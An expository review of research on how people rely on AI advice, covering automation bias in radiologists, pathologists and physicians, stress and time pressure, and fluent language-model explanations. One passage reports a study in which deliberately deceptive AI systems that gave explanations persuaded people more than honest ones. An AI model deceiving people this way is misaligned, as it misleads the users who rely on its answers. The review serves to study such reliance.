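Someone who combines the evidence correctly has b = d = 1. The radiologists had a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88. (Agarwal and colleagues call this "automation neglect", and reserve "automation bias" for a b larger than d.)

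Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI system then gives a result that, allowing for what she has already seen, is ten times as likely if the abnormality is present as if it is absent. Her odds should rise to 10 to 4, a probability of 71%. With the estimated weights, she would arrive at 35%.

AI help sometimes did harm because people treated the system's reading as independent of their own, when both came from the same X-ray. Giving the system's advice too little weight cannot explain the harm, since a person who underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction, only not far enough.

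Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray and estimates a 40% probability that the patient has it. The AI system gives an estimate of 30% based on the same shadow. Compared with the 10% base rate, 30% looks like further evidence of disease, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. But the radiologist's estimate already takes the shadow into account. Suppose also that, among patients whose X-rays look this suspicious to her, the system gives an estimate as low as 30% half as often to those who have the abnormality as to those who don't. The system's estimate is then evidence against disease, and she should lower hers to 25%. If she ignores the overlap between the two estimates, the estimated weights raise hers to 50%.

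In this example, her reluctance to trust the system protects her. If she gave its answer full weight and still ignored the overlap, she would end up at 72%. Telling her to trust the AI more would improve her first diagnosis but worsen her second.

Agarwal and colleagues grouped the real cases by what ignoring the overlap would do, then measured the effect of AI help in each group. The right-hand column shows the change in the average distance between a radiologist's probability and the experts' verdict. That distance was 0.22 overall.

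| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of cases | Change with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Moves her the right way, and not too far | 25% | 0.095 closer |
| Moves her the right way, but perhaps too far | 52% | 0.032 further away |
| Moves her the wrong way | 23% | 0.042 further away |

Weighted by their frequency, the gains and losses almost cancel out.

For a common type of finding, the best policy Agarwal and colleagues could construct for assigning X-rays left many cases to the AI system alone and most of the rest to a radiologist who couldn't see its answer. That policy is best only if radiologists keep making the same two mistakes. If they learned to combine the evidence properly, they should see the system's answer much more often. The participants were reading old X-rays in an experiment, but they were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had first diagnosed the patients.

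### When the pair does worse than one of them

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. To compare different tasks, the researchers expressed the differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g). On average, people with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

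The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose among fixed options (−0.27). For tasks such as writing or drawing, the estimate was positive (0.19) but not statistically distinguishable from zero. The result varied even more with whether people or the AI system performed better alone. When people were better, the pair outperformed both the person and the system alone (0.46), but when the system was better, the pair did worse than the system alone (−0.54).

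One of the experiments shows both patterns:

| Task | AI system alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classify pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This is plausible, but among the radiologists neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who gained from AI help. A recent reanalysis cited by Agarwal and colleagues found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically, which is a different skill from being accurate.

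A simpler habit, always giving the machine a little weight, could produce the same pattern. The flood planner, whose typical error was 20, gave a weight of 0.25 to a model whose typical error was 10, and ended up with an error of 15.2, worse than the model alone. If her typical error were 10 and the model's 20, the same weight would give her an error of 9.0, better than either alone. So people with this habit will look wise when they are more accurate than the machine and stubborn when they are less accurate.

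The comparison is demanding because it assumes that somebody knows in advance whether the person or the machine is better at the task. The researchers also identify the better performer from the results, so chance slightly biases the comparison against the pair. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the results provide little evidence about other arrangements, such as giving each side the part of the task it does best.

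These experiments predate most present-day AI systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis in October 2026 for generative AI, with an almost entirely new set of 420 papers. People with AI help again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps with the earlier one, so the results don't show that the shortfall has grown, but it has not disappeared with better technology. The estimate of the shortfall is based only on the 171 of 1,955 results that included a test of the AI system alone.

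AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. In the 2024 analysis, explanations from the AI system made no significant difference, but in the new analysis they were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. The explanations may not be the cause, because the experiments that included them may differ from the rest in other ways.

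### What average trust hides

The radiologists gave the AI system too little weight on average, but in nearly a quarter of cases its answer should have moved them in the opposite direction. A questionnaire about how much they trusted it could not have revealed this.

The planner's average weight on the model can be right even when she weighs its advice badly in each flood. Suppose that in half of all floods the model's typical error is 10 and hers is 20, while in the other half, where a new dam has changed the river, the figures are reversed. The best weights on the model are then 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.5 and give her a typical error of 8.9. If she uses 0.5 every time, her error is 11.2. If she swaps the two weights, she relies on the model too little where it is good and too much where it is poor, and her error is 16.1. Her average weight is still 0.5, so a trainer who looked only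 at the average would find nothing to correct.

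## What stress and time pressure do to reliance

The flood planner who gave her model too little weight had no time limit. In a real flood she might be frightened, with ten minutes to decide, three telephones to answer and no sleep since the day before. Fear, a short deadline, a heavy workload and fatigue can each occur without the others, and they affect the search for evidence in different ways, though people tend to call them all stress.

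### Fear, deadlines and workload

Acute stress is a short, intense reaction to a threat. In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that emotional arousal reduces the number of cues people use, starting with those at the edge of the task. Some arousal can therefore help, because the first cues they drop are often irrelevant. Eran Chajut and Daniel Algom reported in 2003 that people under stress became better at naming the colour of a printed word while ignoring the word itself. With more arousal, people also begin to drop cues that matter. If Easterbrook was right, a frightened operator will probably still see the recommendation flashing in the middle of her screen, but she may miss the gauge to one side that contradicts it.

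Fear can also make people stop searching early. In 1987 Giora Keinan gave 101 students multiple-choice problems on a computer and threatened some of them with electric shocks. The threatened students more often answered before they had looked at all the options, and went through them less systematically. They had no time limit, so they could easily have looked at the rest. Keinan and two colleagues found much the same in another experiment that year, although two results from one laboratory are weaker evidence than an independent replication.

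People under stress may also fall back on habit. Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf (2009) taught volunteers to earn two foods by two different actions, then let them eat their fill of one food. Unstressed volunteers then took the action that produced that food less often, while stressed volunteers carried on as before. Tom Smeets and colleagues (2019) found that the effect depended on how much people's levels of the stress hormone cortisol had risen.

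Stress can bring out good habits as well as bad ones. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American emergency medical clinicians, who spoke of "falling to the level of training" under pressure. The paper also describes an earlier simulation of a cardiac emergency, in which highly stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps but communicated less well, remembered less about the case and performed worse overall. An operator who has drilled reading the second gauge may therefore still read it when frightened, but one who routinely presses "accept" will probably do so then too.

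In 2016, Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand pooled 26 studies of decisions under uncertainty and found that stress made decisions worse by about 0.17 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen stressed person would do worse than a randomly chosen unstressed one about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The harm was concentrated in tasks where taking risks was a bad strategy. This small average effect is a poor guide to how a particular operator will react. According to Hou and colleagues, people who feel able to cope with a demand may concentrate better under stress, while those who feel overwhelmed tend to lose working memory and recall.

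A short deadline can affect a decision even when it doesn't frighten anyone. It cuts off the search for information, so the order in which a person checks things becomes important. A heavy workload divides a person's time among several tasks, even if the deadline stays the same. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's study, participants easily caught a computer's failures when they had nothing else to do, but missed many of them when they also had to steer and manage fuel.

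### Tired operators who checked more

A study of 32 engineering students in Berlin tested whether people rely more on an automated aid when they are tired. The students used the simulated spacecraft life-support system that logs which readings people open to check an aid's diagnoses. Each student worked one session during the day and another from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The researchers had told them that the aid was good but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses.

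The aid was right every time until near the end of the second session, when it gave one wrong diagnosis. Half the students encountered this error at night and half by day. The tired students were more careful with the aid and less prone to complacency and automation bias. They also kept performing well on the main task as long as they had the aid.

These students, however, did worse on two side tasks, recording carbon dioxide levels every minute and confirming a communication link, and they were at greater risk of doing badly once the researchers took the aid away. One explanation is that people who know they are impaired protect the task they consider most important and neglect the others. That should work only if they consider checking the machine part of the important task, as the researchers' warning had encouraged these students to do.

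The result is a useful but narrow corrective. Each student saw only one wrong diagnosis, so the comparison of who accepted it rests on 16 people at night and 16 by day. The students were young, and after a long day their reactions were only about 5% slower than when they were rested. An officer on the fourth day of a crisis may have no spare effort to redirect.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

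Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested time pressure on 28 people working in pathology, including 25 pathologists, two residents and one other staff member. Just over half had more than 15 years of experience. The participants viewed 20 images of stained tissue online and estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each. Pathologists routinely make this estimate because a genetic test can miss a mutation if a sample contains too few tumour cells.

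Participants first judged all 20 images alone. After a two-week break they judged them again, this time with an AI system's estimates. In each round they had no time limit for ten images and a ten-second countdown for each of the other ten. Once the countdown ended, they could no longer use the page freely. The estimates, including the errors, came from a real AI system. The researchers took the 20 images from three public collections and trained the system on other images from one of those collections. The system was highly accurate on about half of the 20 images and made substantial errors on the rest.

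Rosbach and colleagues counted a case as automation bias if a participant's first estimate was on the correct side of a threshold, but the AI system's estimate and the participant's second estimate were both on the wrong side. The threshold was 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one common method of DNA sequencing.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error when working alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
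| Average error with the AI system | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI system (0 = none, 1 = complete) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct first estimates reversed in favour of wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those reversed cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Automation bias was equally frequent with and without the countdown, at about 7%, but its consequences appeared worse under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that hurried participants moved closer to the AI system's answer, so they ended up further from the truth when that answer was wrong.

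Both findings are tentative. With 19 cases on each side, the 8.4-point difference in average error has a 95% margin of roughly 13 points either way, even before accounting for the fact that several cases may come from the same person. Rosbach and colleagues did not test the difference for significance because they had too few cases. The equal counts are also weak evidence, since a true increase of four percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

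The 7% is a share of all 560 assisted estimates, including those in which the AI system was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among cases where bias was possible must be higher. But someone whose estimate is close to 25% may land on the other side of that threshold two weeks later without any influence from a machine. No group judged the images alone a second time, so it isn't clear how many of the 38 reversals would have happened anyway. Without such a group, it is also hard to separate the benefit of the AI system from the benefit of practice.

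The rise in reliance was statistically significant, but it may not have been a mistake. The participants' own estimates became less accurate under pressure, and people should give more weight to advice when their estimates get worse. Suppose the AI system's typical error was the same as an unhurried pathologist's, and their errors were independent. The formula from the flood example then gives a best weight on the system of 0.50 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. That increase is about as large as the one Rosbach and colleagues measured. Hurried pathologists with the AI system were also more accurate, on average, than unhurried pathologists without it.

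More experienced participants relied on the system less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. Higher confidence during the assisted round was associated with greater reliance.

### Time before the advice and time after it

In other experiments, pressure has increased over-reliance, left it unchanged, or made people stick to their own answers. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked online participants to choose medicines for sick aliens, each with its own set of logical rules. A simulated AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw the recommendation at the start, and others only after giving a first answer. Half of all participants had two timers on the screen, one for the whole session and one that allowed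 60 seconds for each alien. When the 60 seconds ran out, the timer only turned red and went into negative numbers.

The main comparison comes from their second experiment, with 316 people. A best answer scored 1 and a second-best one 0.5.

| Arrangement | Flawed recommendations followed, without → with timers | Seconds per puzzle | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | – | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 |
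| Advice first | 41% → 59% | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 |
| Advice after a first answer | 36% → 44% | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 |

Timers made people much more likely to follow flawed advice when they saw the advice before answering. The increase was smaller, and only marginal, when they had to commit to their own answer first. Swaroop and colleagues explain this as anchoring, in which people start from the machine's answer and stop adjusting it sooner when they are in a hurry.

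Yet people with timers and early advice lost very little accuracy and nearly doubled their speed. At those averages, a participant would earn about 12 points in a twenty-minute session without timers and about 22 with them. That trade-off might be worthwhile in a crowded clinic, but not if one wrong decision could do more harm than a dozen right ones could make up for.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between periods with and without timers. Over-reliance increased with the timers, but too little to be significant, possibly because participants who had worked under pressure kept up the pace after the timers disappeared. People may therefore continue to make decisions as if they were short of time just after a rush has ended.

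In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied how long people had to study a problem before answering and how long they had to reconsider after seeing an AI system's suggestion. The effect of less study time depended on the task. More time to reconsider made people more likely to follow the suggestion. Participants generally kept their first answers, so a person who runs out of time to reconsider tends to stay with her own answer, whether or not it is correct.

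In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) limited how long 129 participants could look at pairs of faces, but not how long they could take to answer. Participants saw each pair for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, decided whether the faces showed the same person, and then saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system that they knew was right 92.3% of the time. They changed their minds on 17.7% of the two-second pairs and 14.8% of the ten-second pairs.

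Less accurate first answers explain the extra switching under time pressure more simply than growing deference does. People's first answers were wrong about 37% of the time after two seconds, compared with 32% after ten, so they disagreed more often with an accurate system and had more occasions to switch. They also accepted the system's errors more often when they had less time. That difference was not significant, but the system made only two errors at each speed. At every speed, people with the system's help were right less than 80% of the time and would have been right more often if they had copied it.

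Two luggage-screening experiments also show that it matters whether an automated aid gives its advice before or after people inspect an X-ray. People had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each one. When the advice came first, the shorter time made decisions worse both with and without the aid. When the advice came after people's own inspection, the shorter time hurt only those without the aid. The shorter time never improved overall performance in either experiment, and people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

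Whether extra reliance does harm depends on how reliable the aid is. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* reports an experiment in which people searching for targets in a simulated drone mission depended more on an automated aid when under time pressure. This improved their results if the aid was highly reliable and worsened them if it wasn't. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid itself, while people in a hurry complied with it and did at least as well as it did. Time pressure can thus overcome algorithm aversion, but it would also override justified doubts about an aid.

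### Following a robot through smoke

Few experiments have studied how people respond to a machine's advice in anything like physical danger. Paul Robinette and colleagues published one in 2016. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, and for half of them it made obvious mistakes on the way. Minutes later, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot stood outside the room and directed people towards an exit they hadn't used before, although they could have left the way they had come in. All 26 participants followed its directions, including those who had seen its earlier mistakes.

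In additional trials with only a few people each, the robot behaved even worse. When it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most participants still didn't leave the way they had entered.

The result is striking, but it is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem. The robot's directions in the main experiment weren't wrong, and a robot that has trouble finding a meeting room may still direct people correctly to a fire exit. Participants may have thought it was part of the building's emergency equipment, or they may have suspected that the fire was staged and cooperated. The sample was also small. If only four in five people would follow a robot after seeing it fail, all 13 people in a group of 13 would still follow it about once in 18 attempts. The experiment does show that people may follow a machine that has recently failed if an alarm is ringing and it gives the only clear instruction,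 even though a recent failure lowers trust in many laboratory tasks.

### Which step runs out of time

These results conflict less if one asks what the pressure prevented people from doing.

| Step cut short | What the person is left with | Likely effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Forming her own view | A vague opinion, or none | It rises, which helps if the machine is accurate |
| Checking the output | The machine's answer as it stands | It rises, for wrong answers as well as right ones |
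| Acting on her conclusion | Her first answer, or whatever happens by default | It falls if she had already decided for herself, and otherwise depends on the default |

Hua and colleagues gave participants less time to form their own view, and the participants switched to the machine's answer more often. In the alien task, people who saw the advice first could save time by not checking it, and they accepted more flawed recommendations. Cao and colleagues shortened only the last step, and participants kept their initial answers. The pathologists' countdown shortened every step at once, so it can't show which step caused the rise in reliance.

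The last step is easy to overlook because it doesn't depend on what a person believes. Suppose an operator can accept a recommendation with one key but needs ten seconds to enter a different order. If she discovers an error with five seconds left, she can only accept the recommendation or do nothing. If she is on the loop, doing nothing lets the machine proceed, and the record will look as if she had trusted it.

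This explanation fits the results partly because it was devised after they were known. Swaroop and colleagues didn't measure how people divided their time between studying a puzzle and checking the advice, and the mixed results on study time in Cao and colleagues' experiment suggest that the type of task matters too. A proper test would vary all three periods independently with the same people and the same machine. Using a machine also isn't the same as deferring to it. When Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues put planners of simulated missile strikes under time pressure, the planners used the automation more often but did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

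### How far a countdown resembles danger

A laboratory deadline has only the shortage of time in common with a life-threatening situation. In the experiment on treating aliens, participants earned seven dollars, with a three-dollar bonus for the best performer in each group, and nobody was harmed if they were late. Rosbach and colleagues point out that even in routine pathology, time pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting, not from a countdown. They also note that estimating tumour cells doesn't have the immediate life-or-death consequences of some other medical work.

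Real danger could change the results in either direction. An operator who fears for her life has a far stronger reason to check than a volunteer does, but she may be too frightened to take in what she sees. Unlike the volunteer, she also seldom knows exactly how much time she has, so she may skip a check she had time for.

Experimenters can't put people in mortal danger to find out how it affects their reliance on machines. Keinan's students expected electric shocks but had no machine to advise them, while the pathologists, the face-matchers and the participants who treated imaginary aliens had a machine's advice but little to fear. Robinette and colleagues came closest to combining fear with machine advice, in a study where 26 people had a robot to guide them and the corridor was filled with harmless smoke.

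## Machines that supply reasons as well as answers

The robot in the smoke-filled corridor pointed towards an exit but gave no reason. A large language model, a program such as ChatGPT that generates text on request, can give reasons for almost any answer, right or wrong. It can also summarise the evidence, answer questions it has never been tested on, and present its conclusion like a professional report. Each of these abilities can lead people to rely on it too much in a different way.

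### Fluent reasons

Someone who can give a convincing argument for her answer is more likely to be right than someone who can't, so listeners sensibly treat good reasons as evidence. That evidence is weaker the more often wrong answers come with equally good reasons.

Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. If the adviser is a colleague who gives convincing reasons for 90% of her right answers and 30% of her wrong ones, convincing reasons have a likelihood ratio of 3 and raise the chance that she is right to 92%. If the adviser is a language model that gives convincing reasons for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, the ratio is about 1.06, and the chance rises only to 81%. People who give the model's reasons as much weight as their colleague's will be much too confident in its answers.

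*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an experiment with older AI systems, asked people to judge news headlines and trivia. Some saw only the AI's verdict of true or false, and others also saw a reason for it. Deceptive systems that gave reasons convinced people more than honest systems did. This shows how persuasive a false explanation can be, but an aid that is wrong by accident may give less persuasive explanations.

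*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured wording makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly. The bias can be large even when wrong answers come without reasons. In the mammography experiment mentioned earlier, 27 radiologists saw what they believed was an AI system's suggested category for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

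### Summaries in place of evidence

An operator can check an alarm against a second instrument. An intelligence analyst with forty reports and ten minutes may ask a language model for both a conclusion and a summary so that she doesn't have to read the reports herself. If the model missed the one report that contradicts its conclusion, its summary will probably omit that report too. Checking the conclusion against the summary is then like comparing two displays fed by the same sensor. To check the conclusion independently, she has to open the reports.

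Citations should help because they point to the original evidence. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether each source the model cited supported its answer.

| | No cited source judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
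|---|---|---|
| Physicians adopted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physicians resisted wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

Physicians followed the model more often when a source seemed to support its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. They also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their sensitivity (d′), counting adoption of correct advice as a hit and adoption of wrong advice as a false alarm, was about 1.0 without a supportive source and 0.35 with one.

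The citations may not have caused all of this, because the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random. A wrong answer with a real source behind it may be harder to recognise as wrong, and a physician who already believes an answer may judge its sources generously.

### Questions without a track record

Engineers can measure an alarm's error rate because it performs the same task every time. An officer may ask a language model to summarise a treaty and then to estimate a missile's range, and its success at the first task is weak evidence that it will succeed at the second. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) lists this breadth of tasks and fluent explanations as differences between language models and older aids.

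The officer who needed about 480 error-free cases before she could safely stop checking a machine would need that many for each kind of question she asks a language model. For 50 unrelated kinds, she would need about 24,000. Developers publish benchmark scores, which measure the share of a fixed set of test questions that a model answers correctly, but a crisis is likely to raise questions unlike those in the test. The user may then have only a general impression of the model, formed on easier questions.

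A specialised alarm also gives no information outside its field, so the user remains aware that she doesn't know. A language model usually gives an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who receive AI advice are less willing to admit they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they have a financial incentive to be accurate. Early in a crisis, though, "we don't know yet" may be the most accurate assessment anyone can give.

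### The look of a finished document

An official assessment with numbered paragraphs, source notes and a stated level of confidence used to take hours to write, and several people often read it before it reached a decision-maker. Its format was therefore some evidence that somebody had checked it. A language model can produce the same format in seconds without anyone checking the content.

The reader may also be several steps removed from the person who used the model. If nobody tells her that a model wrote the assessment, she has no reason to apply any doubts she has about AI. This is an inference from how offices work and has weaker support than the other three causes. In the experiments below, participants knew which answers came from a machine, so the results don't show what happens when a reader can't tell.

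### The Wharton experiments

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied what they call cognitive surrender, the adoption of an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. Participants in their three experiments each solved seven puzzles of the bat-and-ball type, in which a wrong answer comes to mind first. Most of them could consult ChatGPT if they wished. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, each with a short rationale. (It ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but its age matters little because the researchers controlled its answers.)

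In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles in a laboratory. Those without ChatGPT solved 45.8% of them. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time.

Press accounts have reported that people followed ChatGPT's wrong answers about three quarters of the time. This matches the 73.2% found across all three experiments, but that figure counts only puzzles on which people chose to consult ChatGPT. In the first experiment, people consulted ChatGPT and followed its answer on about 42% of all the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer.

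The three-quarters figure also overstates the advice's effect, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. Access to a faulty assistant lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. If the assistant made no difference on puzzles where people didn't consult it, it must have lowered accuracy by about 27 points on those where they did. So roughly half of those who consulted it followed its wrong advice but would probably have been wrong without it.

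ChatGPT raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77% with ChatGPT and 65% without it, while average accuracy was about 51% with it and 46% without it. In the third experiment, people were equally confident whether the assistant had been right or wrong.

The second experiment limited some of its 485 participants to 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without ChatGPT, the limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. Among people who used ChatGPT at least twice, the limit cut accuracy from 80% to 71% when ChatGPT was right and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong. People with correct advice and a time limit therefore did much better than people with neither ChatGPT nor a limit.

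It is less clear whether the time limit made people more likely to follow wrong answers. In the second experiment, people followed 75% of the wrong answers without the limit and 72% with it. A combined analysis of all three experiments found a rate of about 80% under time pressure, a barely significant increase.

In the third experiment, 450 people worked online. Some of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20% in the other group, and followed correct answers slightly more often (92% against 88%). They had become better at telling good advice from bad, rather than more suspicious of all advice, but they still followed more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback helped, because participants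 received either both or neither.

### A new phenomenon or a new name?

Shaw and Nave argue that automation bias refers to specific errors, while cognitive surrender is a broader disposition in which a person stops reasoning and takes the machine's judgement as her own. Cognitive surrender can therefore occur even when the machine is right, and they do not think it is always irrational. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person gives part of a task to a machine, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking.

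Surrender and offloading are defined differently, but the experiments do not measure that difference. Shaw and Nave counted a response as surrender if a participant consulted ChatGPT and followed its wrong answer, and as offloading if she rejected that answer and solved the puzzle. A participant who worked through the rationale and found it persuasive would count as having surrendered, even though she had reasoned about it. One who accepted a correct answer without thinking would count as neither.

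Shaw and Nave mostly measured a familiar commission error, in which people accept the tempting answer without doing the arithmetic. Jovchevski and colleagues call this weak automation bias. Shaw and Nave's more original suggestion is that people may come to believe that the machine's reasoning was their own. An investigator who asks an officer why she made a decision would need to know about this possibility. The rise in confidence fits their suggestion, but it also fits ordinary trust in ChatGPT. Researchers could test the suggestion directly by asking people some time later which parts of an argument they had thought of themselves.

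### Physicians with deliberately wrong advice

Bat-and-ball puzzles are not much like professional work, and the people solving them had no special training. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial with physicians, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 physicians practised in Pakistan and had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional references.

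Half the physicians received recommendations with no errors, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
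| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Twenty hours of training did not make them immune to its errors, but without an untrained group the trial can't show whether the training helped.

The study also had no group without ChatGPT, which makes the gap hard to interpret. The physicians who received three wrong recommendations also missed out on three correct ones, so even someone who spotted and ignored every error would have had less help than a colleague in the other group. The 14-point gap therefore combines the harm of bad advice with the lack of good advice. Shaw and Nave did include people without an assistant, and found that those with a faulty assistant did worse than those with none.

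*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reported similar results. Suggestions from language models helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

AI advice without planted errors is often useful. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial in which physicians diagnosed better with AI help than with conventional resources, whether the AI system gave the first opinion or the second. But the physicians with AI help did not clearly outperform the AI system alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across many tasks.

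### Do explanations expose errors?

The argument for explanations is that they let people see where a machine went wrong. A radiologist can dismiss an AI system's diagnosis of pneumonia if the explanation shows that it was based on a label in the corner of the X-ray, which she could not have learned from the diagnosis alone.

The evidence on explanations has often been disappointing. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues, using the AI systems of the time, found that explanations made people more likely to accept a system's answer whether or not it was correct. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

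In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from an AI system. About half of them also saw how the car's features had influenced the system's answer. The researchers altered some of the system's inputs so that it was right only half the time, and participants received no feedback. On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so the advice made their answers slightly less accurate overall.

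People who found the system more transparent made more helpful switches and more harmful ones, by almost the same amount. Matschak and colleagues attribute the harmful switches to the beliefs that the system was competent and that it was responsible for the outcome, both of which went with perceived transparency. Among people who held these beliefs equally strongly, those who found the system more transparent made fewer harmful switches. Understanding the system may therefore have prevented some harmful switches, while the trust that came with it caused more.

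This is weaker evidence against explanations than it sounds. The researchers assigned explanations at random, but they could only ask people how transparent the system seemed, and people who already trusted it may have rated it as more transparent for that reason. The correlation between seeing an explanation and harmful switches was only 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. The study shows that perceived transparency, trust and agreement are correlated, but it does not establish that the explanations caused errors.

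### When explanations make checking easier

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's output is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

A machine might report that 8,633 is not prime and add that it equals 89 × 97. Finding those factors by hand takes a long time, but multiplying them takes a minute, and anyone who does so no longer needs to trust the machine. A reader has no such test for an argument that an adversary is probably bluffing. To find out whether it is sound, she has to gather and weigh the evidence herself, which is most of the original task.

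An explanation can also discourage a check that it has made easier. In the earlier checking example, a check costs 5 and saves 8 on average if the machine is wrong 1% of the time, so it is worthwhile. Suppose the machine adds an explanation that lowers the cost of a check to 2, which makes checking even more worthwhile. If the explanation also persuades the operator that the machine is wrong only 0.2% of the time, she expects a check to save only 1.6, so she stops checking.

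An explanation is therefore most useful if it directs the operator to evidence she can quickly check herself, such as a radar track on another screen. The number of possibilities it mentions may matter less. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who saw a language model's standard output scored 5.0 percentage points higher than those without advice, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses scored 2.5 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

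### Stated confidence

A confidence rating can show people where to look for errors even if it doesn't explain them. Suppose a machine gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and an operator has time to check 20. If she picks 20 at random, she will find two errors on average. If the 20 answers with the lowest confidence ratings include eight of the errors, she can find eight by checking those. If the ratings are just as high for wrong answers as for right ones, she will still find only two on average by checking the 20 lowest-rated answers.

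People don't always use such ratings. Bartlett and McCarley's participants, who sorted coloured dots, did no better when the aid reported how strong its evidence was. But physicians benefited in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a randomised trial with much the same design as the one in Pakistan. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

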